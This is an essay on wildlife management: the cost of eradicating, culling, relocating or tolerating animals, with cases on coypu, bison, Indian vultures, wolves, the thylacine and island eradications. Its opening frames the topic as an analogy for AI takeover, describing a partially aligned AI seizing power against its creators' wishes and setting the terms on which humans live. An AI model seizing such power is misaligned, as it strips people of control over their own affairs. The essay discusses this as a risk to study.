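# When powerful agents spare, relocate or exterminate weaker creatures: evidence from wildlife management

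## The question, the options and a way to compare them

Humans can wipe out almost any species of large animal, and they have wiped out many, deliberately or by accident. They have also fenced large animals into reserves, trucked them to other valleys, shot a quota of them every year, paid farmers to tolerate them, and spent public money to bring them back. What decides which treatment an animal gets? This is a question about wildlife policy, but it also interests people who think about artificial intelligence, because an AI system might one day hold the same kind of power over humans.

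People have long campaigned against troublesome animals. Scotland had a law to control bird damage by 1424, and some of the first laws in the American colonies put bounties on wolves and foxes, as Nyhus recounts in *Human–Wildlife Conflict and Coexistence* (2016). Such campaigns removed wolves from large parts of Europe and the continental United States, and contributed to the extinction of three subspecies of tiger and of the Falklands wolf. Others failed. Coyotes and red foxes spread despite efforts to control them, and *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) found no campaign that had cleared a well-established introduced vertebrate pest from a whole continent. Large animals have fared worse, since most breed slowly and are easy to find. Yet wolf numbers in the United States rose quickly once the government listed the species under the Endangered Species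 Act. Americans were still able to kill wolves, so a change in the balance of power does not explain the recovery.

No AI system holds that sort of power over people today. Researchers who worry that one could use the term AI takeover for an outcome in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. This could happen without any fighting, since people would find it hard to remove an AI that already ran enough of the world's computers, companies and weapons. Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and what people want from it. Developers shape those goals indirectly, through training, so the goals can end up close to what people want but not the same. A partially aligned AI has goals that overlap with human interests in some respects, but not enough for it to act as people would want once it holds power. For example, it might aim to keep people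 fed and healthy but place no value on letting them run their own affairs. If such an AI took over, it would set the terms on which humans live, much as people now do for wolves.

Writers on AI already cite cows, horses and wildlife, some as grounds for fear and some as grounds for hope. They include Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, two researchers who disagree about whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spare them. Budgets, counts of animals killed and court cases show how people have used their power over wild animals, and it makes sense to establish that record accurately before drawing conclusions from it.

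### What wildlife managers do

Wildlife management is the deliberate effort to influence how many wild animals there are, where they live, and how they get on with the people nearby. Much of it deals with the damage animals do. Nyhus describes this part as "the science and art of diminishing the negative consequences of wildlife" while keeping or enhancing the good ones.

Governments do most of the large-scale work, though farmers, hunters, conservation groups and villages also do a lot. In 2014 the US Department of Agriculture's Wildlife Services branch scattered or harassed about 28 million animals and killed 2.7 million, more than half of them starlings, house sparrows, pigeons and blackbirds. In Italy wild animals belong to the state, so public authorities must compensate people for the damage the animals do, and responsibility is spread across many institutions. To find out what the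 country was spending on one rodent species, the coypu, Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues (2007), in *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication*, contacted 297 institutions, including game departments, parks, drainage authorities and two mountain communities.

### The options

Coexistence means leaving animals where they are while people bear, reduce or share the harm they cause. Methods include guard dogs, night corrals, electric fences and compensation payments. *What is Human-Wildlife Coexistence?*, a 2026 briefing paper by the Human-Wildlife Conflict & Coexistence Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), describes coexistence as a deliberate choice that is compatible with some conflict. Animals and people still hurt each other occasionally, and institutions keep the damage at a level that people accept. The group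 expects that this will often require actively managing the animals, so in practice coexistence can overlap with culling.

Translocation means capturing animals in one place and releasing them in another. Confinement is similar, but the animals are kept behind a fence, in a reserve or in a zoo. Either way, people get the land back and the animals live, except for those that die from capture or release.

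Culling means killing part of a population to reduce its numbers, without trying to eliminate it. The survivors breed, so managers have to repeat the cull for as long as they want to keep the population smaller.

Eradication is the deliberate removal of every individual of a species from a defined area, such as an island or a county. Bomford and O'Brien also require a fixed end date, because a campaign without one is culling. They quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who judged that most attempts to eliminate populations had ended as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting". Extinction is the death of the last individual of a species anywhere, so clearing rats from an island does not threaten rats with extinction. Many modern targets are invasive species, which people brought to a place where they harm native life or human interests, but governments once targeted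 native animals such as wolves too.

Managers can also do nothing. According to *Invasive Species Management Options*, the Pacific Invasives Initiative's guide to dealing with introduced species on islands, this is defensible when action would cost more than it saves, when nothing effective is feasible, or when the animals do little damage.

By-product loss is the destruction of animals by activities that have some other aim, such as farming or trade. It differs from all the options above because no agency chooses it as a policy. Nyhus cites estimates that traffic on US roads kills 89 to 340 million birds a year, at least thirty times the number of animals that Wildlife Services killed on purpose in 2014. A rule for choosing among wildlife policies does not apply to such deaths, because the people who cause them are deciding about something else.

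### A rule for comparing them

Where somebody does choose, a simple sum helps to show what the choice turns on:

Total cost of an option = K + (a + d)/r + wH

K is the initial cost of the helicopters, traps, fences or trucks. The yearly cost of keeping the option going is a, and d is the damage the animals still do each year once the option is in place. Both continue indefinitely. Dividing them by r, the discount rate, turns them into a single sum of money today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the decision-maker marks down future costs and benefits. A cost of a at the end of every year is worth a/(1 + r) + a/(1 + r)² + … today, which adds up to a/r. At 5 per cent, a cost of 100,000 dollars a year for ever is equivalent to 2 million dollars now, because 2 million dollars in the bank would earn 100,000 dollars a year.

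Animals may also bring in money, which counts as a negative amount in d. Bomford and O'Brien mention Australia's lucrative exports of feral pig meat, which a successful eradication would end.

So far this is ordinary pest economics. *Prevention, Eradication, and Containment of Invasive Species* (Burnett, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006), which includes cases from Hawaii, treats the best policy as the one that minimises expected damage plus the costs of prevention and control. More complete models let the population grow and spread, and let damage and control costs change with it. The rule here holds a and d constant, which makes it easy to work by hand but makes any option under which the animals keep multiplying look better than it is.

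In the last term, wH, H is the harm that an option does to the animals. *Minimising number killed in long-term vertebrate pest management programmes* (Warburton, Tompkins and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for it. The formula multiplies the harm to each animal by the number of animals affected in each of four groups, then adds the results: target animals killed, target animals injured, bystanders killed and bystanders injured. Bystanders can make up most of the total. During Britain's eradication of the muskrat, a North American rodent, the traps took about seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles, according to figures in Bomford and O'Brien.

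Repeated culling also adds to H. Warburton and colleagues modelled the control of brushtail possums, Australian marsupials that spread bovine tuberculosis in New Zealand, on 1,000 hectares with room for 10,000 of them. Killing half the possums and then holding the population at that level killed about 26,000 over 30 years. Killing nine-tenths and then holding the population at that lower level killed about 13,000. Both totals exceed the number of possums alive at the start. The cull that looks milder killed twice as many because populations usually grow fastest when their habitat is about half full, so there were more young to kill every year. However, the nine-tenths cull cost more than twice as much over the 30 years as any of the other three strategies in the model.

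The weight, w, is how much the decision-maker will give up to avoid one unit of harm to the animals. It can be zero. New Zealand farmers shoot Bennett's wallabies to protect their pasture, and Warburton and colleagues calculate that these farmers are most likely to choose the strategy that kills the most wallabies. Somebody would have to pay them to kill fewer. Researchers can also try to measure a weight. Faunalytics' *What Trade-Offs Will The Public Accept In Predator Control Debates?* describes a study in which New Zealanders chose between pairs of predator-control methods that differed in animal suffering, financial cost and other respects. Researchers can use enough of these choices to estimate how much extra cost people will accept for less suffering.

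A legal penalty adds to the cost of an option, while a ban removes the option however cheap it was. When the US Navy tried to eradicate feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, by shooting them from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy had to restrict itself to nonlethal methods, which Bomford and O'Brien report were ineffective.

### A worked example

Suppose a herd of large grazing animals raids the crops in a farming valley. All the figures in this example are invented. Amounts of money are in millions of dollars, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and H is on a scale where moving the herd counts as 1 and killing it counts as 4.

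| Option | K | a + d | (a + d)/r | H | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Relocation | 1.5 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.7 + w |
| Eradication | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.2 + 4w |

A decision-maker who gives the animals no weight picks eradication, at 2.2 million dollars. Eradication and relocation have equal totals when 2.2 + 4w = 2.7 + w, at a weight w of about 0.17. Relocation and coexistence have equal totals when 2.7 + w = 3.2, at a weight of 0.5. So eradication has the lowest total below 0.17, relocation between 0.17 and 0.5, and coexistence above 0.5.

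At a weight of 0.15, eradication beats relocation by 50,000 dollars, but at 0.2 it loses by 100,000 dollars. Two valleys with the same herd, the same crops and nearly the same feelings about animals could therefore make different choices, with one eradicating the herd and the other relocating it.

Changes in cost can also change which option is best, even if the weight stays the same. If better fences cut the yearly cost of coexistence from 150,000 dollars to 100,000, its total would fall to 2.2 million, and coexistence would be the best option at any weight above zero. The risk of failure raises the expected cost of eradication. If a failed campaign kills as many animals as a successful one and the valley then has to pay for coexistence anyway, a one-in-six chance of failure adds half a million dollars. That erases eradication's advantage over relocation, provided that relocation itself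 works.

Less obviously, a higher discount rate favours coexistence, because eradication is an investment whose returns lie far in the future. At 10 per cent, coexistence costs 1.7 million dollars, relocation 2.1 million plus w, and eradication 2.1 million plus 4w, so coexistence is cheapest even for someone who gives the animals no weight. At 2 per cent, eradication is cheapest up to a weight of 0.67, four times the original threshold. Bomford and O'Brien make the same point with a hypothetical eradication that may pay for itself within 30 years at a discount rate of zero but does not pay at 10 per cent.

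If relocation were not an option, the decision-maker would switch straight from eradication to coexistence at a weight of 0.25. Relocation therefore saves the herd when the weight is between 0.17 and 0.25, but between 0.25 and 0.5 it moves animals that people would otherwise have left in place.

The cost of sparing is what the stronger party forgoes by leaving the weaker one alive. Here it is 1 million dollars, the difference between the cost of coexistence and the money cost of eradication. This figure is most informative as a share of the payer's resources, since a million dollars is a heavy burden for forty farms but negligible for a national treasury.

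### Eradication and permanent culling compared in practice

Panzacchi and colleagues made what they describe as the first cost-benefit comparison of eradication with permanent control. They studied the coypu, a large South American rodent that escaped from European fur farms, eats crops and burrows into riverbanks. England eradicated its coypu, which lived in East Anglia, in a campaign that began in 1981, killed 34,822 animals and cost about 5 million euros over 11 years. Italy tried to control its coypu by culling. In the six years from 1995 to 2000, the Italian authorities killed 220,688 at a total cost of 14.2 million euros, but the animals kept spreading.

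Those totals overstate the case for eradication. Only 2.6 million euros of the Italian sum went on control. The rest was damage, mostly to riverbanks, whereas the English figure covers only the campaign. The Italian operations also covered nearly eight times the area. Per square kilometre, the English eradication had a one-off cost of about 930 euros, while coypu cost Italy about 91 euros in 2000. If Italy had to pay those 91 euros every year indefinitely, the rule would favour eradication at any discount rate below roughly 10 per cent. This rough estimate assumes that eradication would cost as much per square kilometre in Italy as in East Anglia. It might well cost more, because Italy's waterways connect coypu populations and the animals would return.

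The death toll also favours eradication in this case. At the rate recorded in the year 2000, Italian culling takes little more than four years to kill as many coypu per square kilometre as the whole English campaign did, and it has no end date. In the invented valley, giving the animals more weight counted against eradication because the alternatives left most of the herd alive. It can count in favour of eradication when the alternative is an endless cull. Faunalytics notes the argument, in New Zealand's debate over poisoning introduced predators, that successful eradication stops the killing and suppression does not.

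By the time anyone calculated the costs, Italy's coypu were too widespread to eradicate. Panzacchi and colleagues observe that politicians often reject eradication because of its high immediate cost, and act only when the damage has become unbearable and the animals are everywhere. Spain at that time had only a few hundred coypu, in a small number of colonies in the north, and its authorities had not considered any plan to remove them.

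## Animals destroyed as a by-product of human activity

People have wiped out hundreds of species since 1500, and for most of them there is no sign that anyone intended to. The standard account is roughly that sailors let rats ashore, farmers cleared forests and hunters sold what they shot, and the species disappeared as a result. Some conservation scientists put more weight on deliberate killing, and the available statistics were not designed to settle the question.

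### What caused the known extinctions

The main record of extinct species is the Red List, the IUCN's catalogue of species and their risk of extinction. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 989 extinct species in it. Gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, made up 28 per cent. Vascular plants and birds made up 17 per cent each, ray-finned fishes 10 per cent and mammals 9 per cent. Wolves and tigers, which get most of the attention in debates about conflict with wildlife, are not typical of the species that have gone extinct.

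Islands make up about 5 per cent of the world's land but account for 61 per cent of extinctions since the 1500s (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022, *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*). Many island animals had evolved without mammalian predators and had nowhere to escape to when people introduced them. The Spanish ecology centre CREAF (2026) reports that every native reptile has disappeared from Rodrigues, in the Indian Ocean. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists invasive species as a cause of 261 out of 782 animal extinctions, more than hunting, harvesting or agriculture. On continents, the leading cause is habitat loss. Saban and Wiens, who analysed 912 extinctions, also looked at species now at risk. Most of these live on the mainland, where people are destroying their habitat (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and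 animal groups, study shows*).

Bird extinctions are the best documented. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) linked invasive species to 58.2 per cent of the bird species lost since 1500, hunting to 52.4 per cent and agriculture to 14.9 per cent. The figures total more than 100 per cent because an extinction can have several causes, and the researchers counted every threat they judged responsible for at least a tenth of the decline. They inferred the causes of some older extinctions from what was happening to other species in the same place, so the percentages are less precise than their decimal points suggest.

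Hunting therefore contributed to about half of the bird extinctions. Hunters kill on purpose, but they seldom want to wipe out the species. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* recounts how colonial-era hunters quickly exterminated Steller's sea cow, a huge marine mammal. Anyone who lived by hunting sea cows would have preferred more of them. Some people did not even realise what hunting had done. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* quotes the nineteenth-century naturalist James Orton, who could not say whether geological upheaval, other animals or a changing climate had wiped out the great auk, a flightless seabird, despite clear evidence of overhunting. If there had been a campaign to exterminate the bird, Orton would presumably have heard of it.

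### How many extinctions were deliberate?

Persecution means killing animals because of the harm they do, or seem to do. It is hard to separate from other killing in the statistics, because the IUCN's classification of threats puts persecution under the same main heading as hunting for food or trade. Nearly half of extinct bird species have no hunting of any kind in their record, so even if all the recorded hunting were persecution, it would have affected only slightly more than half of the lost species.

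The true share is probably far below that maximum. Farmers and gamekeepers have shot hawks and eagles for centuries, yet Szabo and colleagues found no extinctions among the 550 species and subspecies in that family. Parrots, rails, finches and pigeons accounted for more than a third of all extinctions. Parrots do raid crops, so persecution may have caused some of these. The lack of extinctions among hawks and eagles could also be partly luck, since it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of families they had tested.

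Treves and Santiago-Ávila take the opposite view in *Myths and assumptions about human-wildlife conflict and coexistence*. They write that "recent extinctions often resulted from humans retaliating against wildlife" that threatened people's interests or seemed to. They base this on two earlier works rather than a count of species. One, by Rosie Woodroffe and Joshua Ginsberg, is about the local extinction of carnivore populations inside protected areas. Treves and Santiago-Ávila also focus mainly on larger animals that eat livestock or frighten people, and their definition of conflict excludes incidental harm.

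Retaliatory killing may well explain the loss of large predators such as the Falklands wolf and three subspecies of tiger, but it cannot explain most extinctions. Even if every extinct mammal on the Red List had been killed in retaliation, that would account for only 9 per cent of all the extinct species listed. Deliberate killing is a serious danger to large predators, but the average species is in much more danger from harm that people cause without thinking about it.

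Missing data probably make deliberate killing look more important than it was. The IUCN lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, and *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* points out that this leads to underestimates. Other species vanished before scientists described them. Szabo and colleagues cite an estimate that Pacific islands lost around 2,000 bird species, mostly rails and mostly before 1500. People probably did not set out to exterminate many of those.

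### The slaughter of the bison

Hunting for sale is hard to classify as a by-product, because the hunter intends each death but not the total. The best-documented example is the North American bison, or buffalo. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011) uses trade statistics, newspapers and hunters' diaries to explain why the animals disappeared so fast.

North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to remove them from the land east of the Mississippi, by farming it and hunting for food. In about 1865 there were still 10 to 15 million, mostly on the Great Plains, where farms covered less than 1 per cent of the land. Hunters killed nearly all of these in little more than ten years, although most observers had expected a slow decline.

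Until 1870 a dead bison was worth little unless it had died in midwinter, when its thick coat could be sold as a robe. Hunters also sold the meat, but transport costs kept that market small, and without refrigerated railway cars the meat had to be salted, cured or smoked. In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn the hides into leather, which was tough enough for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines. After that, a bison was worth money wherever and whenever it died. The London *Times* reported in August 1872 that American tanners had failed with the hides but that English buyers had ordered 10,000 more. The newspaper predicted that if the trade went on, it would take "but a few years to wipe the herds out of existence".

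A good crew of four could kill 60 bison a day. At about 3 dollars a hide and 25 days' hunting a month, the crew earned 4,500 dollars a month before the cost of ammunition and wagons. The same four men could have earned about 200 dollars in other work. Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of men joined the hunt, and many were bad at it. Colonel Richard Dodge, an army officer who wrote about the plains, estimated that five bison died for every hide shipped in 1871, and three for every hide shipped in 1872.

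The southern bison herd was gone by 1879. Sioux resistance kept hide hunters out of most of the northern range until the US Army defeated the Sioux. A railway reached Montana at about the same time. The northern hunt peaked in 1881 or 1882 and was over by 1884.

Nobody recorded how many bison died, so Taylor estimated the number of hides exported by subtracting likely cattle hides from all American hide exports. This gave almost 6 million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, implying a kill of nearly 9 million. The estimate depends on an assumption about how the share of cattle hides going abroad changed between 1870 and 1886, the two years in which he takes bison exports to be zero. British and French import records support the estimate, with the American share of raw hides entering the two countries rising by almost 5 percentage points in 1872–79, from close to nothing. He used Canada for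 comparison because there is no evidence that anyone tanned bison commercially there.

### Why no hunter gained by holding back

Anyone with a rifle could hunt bison and nobody could keep others out, a situation that economists call open access. Comparing it with single ownership shows why it was so destructive. Taylor assumes that a herd with plenty of room grows by about 20 per cent a year. If one company had owned every bison on the plains and could earn 5 per cent at a bank, it would have made more by leaving bison to breed than by selling their hides and banking the money. It would therefore have stopped shooting long before the herd was gone. On plains with room for 15 million bison, a herd of 7.5 million could have supplied 750,000 a year indefinitely.

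Now suppose a thousand crews hunt the bison and none of them owns the herds. A crew that shoots a bison today gets $3. If it spares the animal, there will be 1.2 bison next year on average, worth $3.60, but the chance that the same crew gets them is about one in a thousand. The expected reward for sparing a bison is therefore about a third of a cent. Even a hunter who dearly wanted the herds to last would have little reason to hold back, because his restraint would not save the animal. An agreement among all the crews might have helped, but newcomers could have arrived and shot the bison that members had spared.

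In Taylor's model, a hunter keeps hunting as long as he earns more than the wage, m, that he could get elsewhere. His kill is proportional to his skill, s, and to the size of the herd, N, so if hides sell at a price p, he earns psN. The most skilful hunters therefore give up last, when the herd has shrunk to m/(ps). The new leather raised p, so hunters would quit at a smaller herd size. For the crew above, the 200 dollars available elsewhere is less than a twentieth of the 4,500 from hunting, so if expenses are ignored, the herd could shrink by 95 per cent and hunting would still pay better. In the model, a herd can die out only if hunting still pays when too few animals remain to sustain the herd, and even then extinction is not certain.

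The price of bison hides hardly fell during the slaughter, because cattle hides were a close substitute and bison supplied only 3 or 4 per cent of the hides traded internationally, even in the peak year. If Americans had been the only buyers, millions of extra hides would have glutted the market, and the falling price might have slowed the killing. The price did not rise much when bison became scarce either. A sharp rise might have persuaded ranchers or politicians to protect the remaining herds sooner.

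Taylor claims that the new tanning method, the steady price and open access were together necessary and sufficient for the slaughter. He admits that much of his evidence is circumstantial. The claim is most convincing as an explanation of how fast bison were killed on the American plains. Canada's smaller herd was gone by 1879, before the hide hunters moved north. The main cause there was hunting by Native and Métis people, who killed bison for their own food, for robes and to supply food to the Hudson's Bay Company, a fur-trading firm.

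### Did the US government want the bison gone?

The United States was at war with several of the Plains nations, which depended on bison. Generals Sherman and Sheridan spoke of the benefits of destroying the herds. Interior Secretary Columbus Delano wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Native people depend on farming. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have let only Native hunters kill female bison on federal land, but President Grant never signed it, and it lapsed.

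The historian David Smits has argued that the Army had secret orders to eliminate the bison. Taylor is unconvinced because nobody has found such orders, and in the known accounts soldiers killed tens or hundreds of animals at a time, not hundreds of thousands. He thinks the case for complicity is much stronger. The government knew how to protect a valuable animal, since it limited the killing of Alaskan fur seals to 100,000 a year. It could not have policed all of the Great Plains, but it could have taxed hides at the few ports that exported them. But it was also dealing with a financial panic and the aftermath of the Civil War, and it knew little about the scale of the killing.

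It seems fair to conclude that hunters killed the bison for the hide trade and that some officials chose not to stop them because they were glad to see the killing continue. These officials had nothing against the bison themselves but saw the loss of the herds as a military gain. That loss left the people who lived on the herds hungry and confined to reservations.

### India's vultures

In the 1990s, Indian farmers gave their cattle a painkiller without knowing that it poisoned vultures. India may have had more than 50 million vultures, and within a few years their numbers fell by over 95 per cent, the fastest decline of any bird on record.

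Diclofenac, a drug doctors had prescribed to people for decades, poisoned vultures in India. When its patent expired, Indian companies began selling cheap versions, and from 1994 farmers used them on livestock. Vultures that ate a treated animal's carcass developed kidney failure and died within weeks. Researchers did not discover this until 2004. Before then, people had suspected a new disease, pesticides and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries.

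Vultures had been providing a free public service by disposing of carcasses. A flock can strip a dead cow in 40 minutes, and few bacteria survive a vulture's stomach. Without vultures, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers, and dogs and rats, which spread rabies and other diseases, had more to eat. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) set out to measure the effect on people.

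They compared districts whose habitat suited vultures with districts where it did not, before and after 1994. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, works like this:

Effect = (change in death rate in vulture districts) − (change in death rate in other districts)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both kinds of district equally, such as a national improvement in medicine. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, as they did between 1988 and 1993. The main sample had 153 districts with complete death records up to 2005.

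In their preferred estimate, Frank and Sudarshan find that the loss of vultures added 0.48 deaths a year per 1,000 people in 2000–2005, an increase of 4.7 per cent. The effect was larger in towns, where carcass dumps lie close to houses, and in districts with many livestock, as one would expect if rotting carcasses caused the deaths. They estimate an average of 104,386 extra deaths a year, which they value at 69.4 billion dollars, or 665,000 dollars per life.

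These totals are best treated as rough. Nobody had surveyed India's vultures properly before the collapse because, as Frank and Sudarshan note, people thought them too numerous to count. The researchers used maps of suitable habitat instead of bird counts. The official registers also missed about half of all deaths. When the researchers widened the sample to 324 districts and allowed each state its own trend, the estimate for town and country combined fell by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for towns alone held up. The evidence that losing vultures killed people is good, especially for towns, but the national total could be much lower than 100,000 a year.

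Avoiding even a small fraction of that damage would have justified protecting the vultures. Burning the carcasses of India's cows in incinerators would cost an estimated 768 million dollars a year, and the birds disposed of them for free. The mistake was due to ignorance, since even a government that gave vultures no weight and cared only about its own citizens would have kept diclofenac away from cattle if it had known the consequences.

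Knowing that diclofenac killed vultures did not end its use. India banned the veterinary use of the drug in 2006, but surveys up to 2018 still found farmers using it, often in doses meant for people. The main alternative, meloxicam, costs about the same but takes around four hours to work in cattle, compared with 15 minutes for diclofenac. A farmer with a sick cow gets all the benefit of the faster drug and loses almost nothing when a vulture dies, so he is in much the same position as the bison hunter. The government has since banned several other painkillers that are toxic to vultures, but Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500,000 people dying?* (2024) reports that undercover checks still found banned drugs widely on sale. Vultures also breed slowly, starting at the age of five and laying only one or two eggs a year.

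### What is left

Neither the bison nor India's vultures are extinct. In 1886 William Hornaday, the chief taxidermist at the Smithsonian, went to Montana to shoot bison for a museum display while some remained. He needed two expeditions and four months to find enough. He estimated that fewer than 100 wild bison were left in the Great Plains states.

A few ranchers probably saved the bison from extinction. They caught some of the survivors in the 1870s and 1880s and bred them on private land, where an owner who spared an animal still had it the next year. The federal government didn't protect bison until the mid-1890s. Almost all of today's bison descend from five of these small private herds.

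Most of today's several hundred thousand bison are livestock on commercial ranches. Conservation herds contain a few tens of thousands, about one for every thousand that lived in North America in the sixteenth century. Wild herds occupy less than 1 per cent of the original range, which covered almost 3 million square miles.

Other large mammals have lost land on a similar scale. Christopher Wolf and William Ripple mapped the past and present ranges of the world's large carnivores in 2017 and found that lions had lost 94 per cent of their historical range and tigers 95 per cent. The survivors are remnant populations of species that people have otherwise destroyed. India's three worst-hit vulture species are down to a few thousand birds, perhaps one for every ten thousand alive in 1990. Ecologists call this functional extinction, because too few are left to play their former role in the ecosystem.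 A list of extinct species would leave out all of these animals, as it would have left out the bison in 1886.

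## Deliberate eradication: what it takes and what it costs

Bison hunters quit when the herds became so thin that other work paid better. Anyone who wants to kill every animal has to keep paying hunters beyond that point, when each kill takes longer than the one before. Some governments have done so, but many others have spent money on killing predators and pests for decades without eradicating them.

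### Bounties on wolves

The Massachusetts Bay Colony offered a bounty on wolves in 1630, and other colonies and states followed. A bounty is a fixed payment for proof of a kill, such as a scalp. After the slaughter of the bison on the Great Plains, wolves that had lived on them turned to cattle and sheep. Montana paid bounties on about 80,000 wolves between 1883 and 1918, averaging just over $4 each. Ranchers and professional "wolfers" also laced carcasses with strychnine, which killed other animals that fed on them as well as wolves.

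Bounties can get many wolves killed, but they work poorly for the last ones. The payment stays the same while wolves get harder to find, so hunters eventually stop looking for them. Hunters also lose their bounty income if the wolves disappear, and some took the pups from a den but left the mother alive to have more. England avoided this problem in its coypu campaign by promising the trappers a bonus of up to three times their yearly pay once the coypu were gone. The bonus shrank if they took too long.

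In 1915 the US Congress gave the Bureau of Biological Survey $125,000 to kill wolves and other predators, and the bureau hired salaried hunters. Their pay stayed the same as wolves became scarce, so they could spend weeks tracking a single animal. In Yellowstone National Park, rangers and other hunters killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926, after which the park had no packs. By the 1960s the only wolves in the 48 contiguous states lived in northern Minnesota and on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. The federal government began protecting wolves in the 1970s. The species was never close to extinction, because tens of thousands of wolves survived in Canada and Alaska.

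### The thylacine

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, had no such refuge. It was a striped, meat-eating marsupial about the size of a large dog, and by the time Europeans arrived it lived only in Tasmania. Sheep farmers blamed it for heavy losses, and the colony's parliament agreed by a single vote to put a bounty on it. Between 1888 and 1909 the government paid 2,184 bounties, at 1 pound for an adult and 10 shillings for a young animal. Some landowners paid their own bounties, so the total killed was higher. The government paid for about a hundred animals a year in the first years of the twentieth century, but only 17 in 1908 and two in 1909.

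Tasmania gave the thylacine full legal protection on 10 July 1936. The last known individual died in Hobart's zoo on 7 September that year.

The bounty may not have been enough to cause the extinction by itself. Farmers were also clearing the thylacine's habitat, and hunters were killing the wallabies and other animals that it ate. Some historians have also proposed an epidemic, because the population collapsed so suddenly after 1905. Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *No need for disease*, simulated the thylacine together with its prey and the growing flocks of sheep, and found that hunting and the loss of prey and habitat could together explain the collapse without an epidemic. The thylacine's extinction was therefore partly the result of deliberate killing and partly a by-product of farming and the hunting of its prey.

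It is also doubtful that farmers gained much. Robert Paddle argued in *The Last Tasmanian Tiger* (2000) that they lost many more sheep to dogs, thieves and poor management than to thylacines. If Paddle is right, the farmers badly overestimated the yearly damage (d in the rule for comparing options), and the government paid to remove an animal that did little harm.

### Three conditions for success

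The hunters who cleared wolves from the American West used the same traps, guns and poisons on coyotes, which spread across the continent anyway. In a 1995 paper, *Eradication or Control for Vertebrate Pests?*, Bomford and O'Brien set out three conditions an eradication campaign has to meet, which help explain the difference.

The first is that people must remove animals faster than the survivors replace them, at every population density. Suppose a population would multiply by R in a year if people left it alone, and that people kill a share h of it. The population shrinks only if

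(1 − h) × R < 1, or equivalently h > 1 − 1/R

If a wolf population can grow by 40 per cent a year, killing 29 per cent a year holds it level, and killing more makes it shrink. Coyotes are much harder to reduce, because the survivors of a cull have larger litters and more of the young females breed. Connolly and Longhurst estimated in 1975 that a coyote population could withstand losing 70 per cent of its members every year, and that killing 75 per cent a year would eliminate it in about 50 years.

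The condition must hold at every population density, and it gets harder to meet as a campaign goes on. When few animals remain, each has more food and breeds faster, so R rises. They are also harder to find, so h tends to fall. A campaign can therefore kill nine-tenths of the animals in its first year and then make no further progress.

The second condition is that no animals arrive from outside. Wolves were eradicated from Montana, but packs from Canada were breeding there again by the 1980s. Coypu would also return to Italy from outside if they were eradicated there.

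The third is that every breeding animal must be at risk. If 1 per cent of the rats on an island never eat poisoned bait, dropping more of the same bait will not kill them. The survivors may pass their caution to their young, which makes the next attempt harder. Campaigns therefore usually need a second method for the animals that escape the first.

Bomford and O'Brien add three conditions that are desirable but not essential. Managers should be able to detect animals when very few are left, the discounted benefits should exceed the costs, and the public and politicians should support the campaign, or at least not stop it.

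### Islands

Islands meet the second condition better than anywhere else, because the sea keeps most animals out. Spatz and colleagues found 1,550 reported attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The success rate was 88 per cent.

| Target | Attempts | Success rate | Later reinvasions | Median island size, successful attempts (hectares) | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
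| Rats | 820 | 88% | 135 | about 10 | Poison |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 185 | 92% | 4 | 510 | Hunting |
| Cats | 117 | 87% | 5 | 260 | Trapping |
| Mice | 91 | 73% | 7 | 60 | Poison |
| Rabbits and hares | 89 | 91% | 1 | 90 | Poison |
| Dogs and foxes | 69 | 89% | 2 | 3,500 | Trapping |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 66 | 96% | 7 | 80 | Trapping |
| Pigs | 30 | 92% | 1 | 1,070 | Hunting |

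Eradication attempts succeed less often against mice than against any other animal in the table. Mice travel less than rats, so a small gap in the bait that a rat would soon cross can leave a family of mice unharmed.

The 88 per cent is the share of completed attempts that succeeded, excluding the 167 islands that animals later reinvaded. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78 per cent. For rats it falls to 72 per cent, because they swim well and stow away on boats. Spatz and colleagues also point out that managers tend not to report failures, which would make the true rate lower still. Even so, most attempts succeed, which is impressive given that missing a single pregnant female can undo the work.

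Most of the islands were small, and half of the successful rat eradications took place on islands of about 10 hectares or less, roughly the area of 14 football pitches. Only 300 of the attempts were on inhabited islands, and their success rate was 82 per cent. Residents keep pets and livestock that poison could kill, their houses and rubbish give rats shelter and food, and some residents may object.

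Only 26 eradication attempts took place before 1950. In the 1950s and 1960s, managers mainly hunted goats and other hoofed animals. Rodent campaigns multiplied in the 1980s, after suitable poisons were developed, and in the 1990s managers learned to spread poison bait from the air. The number of attempts per year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area they covered has kept growing because managers have moved on to larger islands and inhabited ones. New Zealand, which has carried out almost a quarter of all attempts, now aims to remove several introduced predators from the entire country by 2050.

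### The last thousand goats

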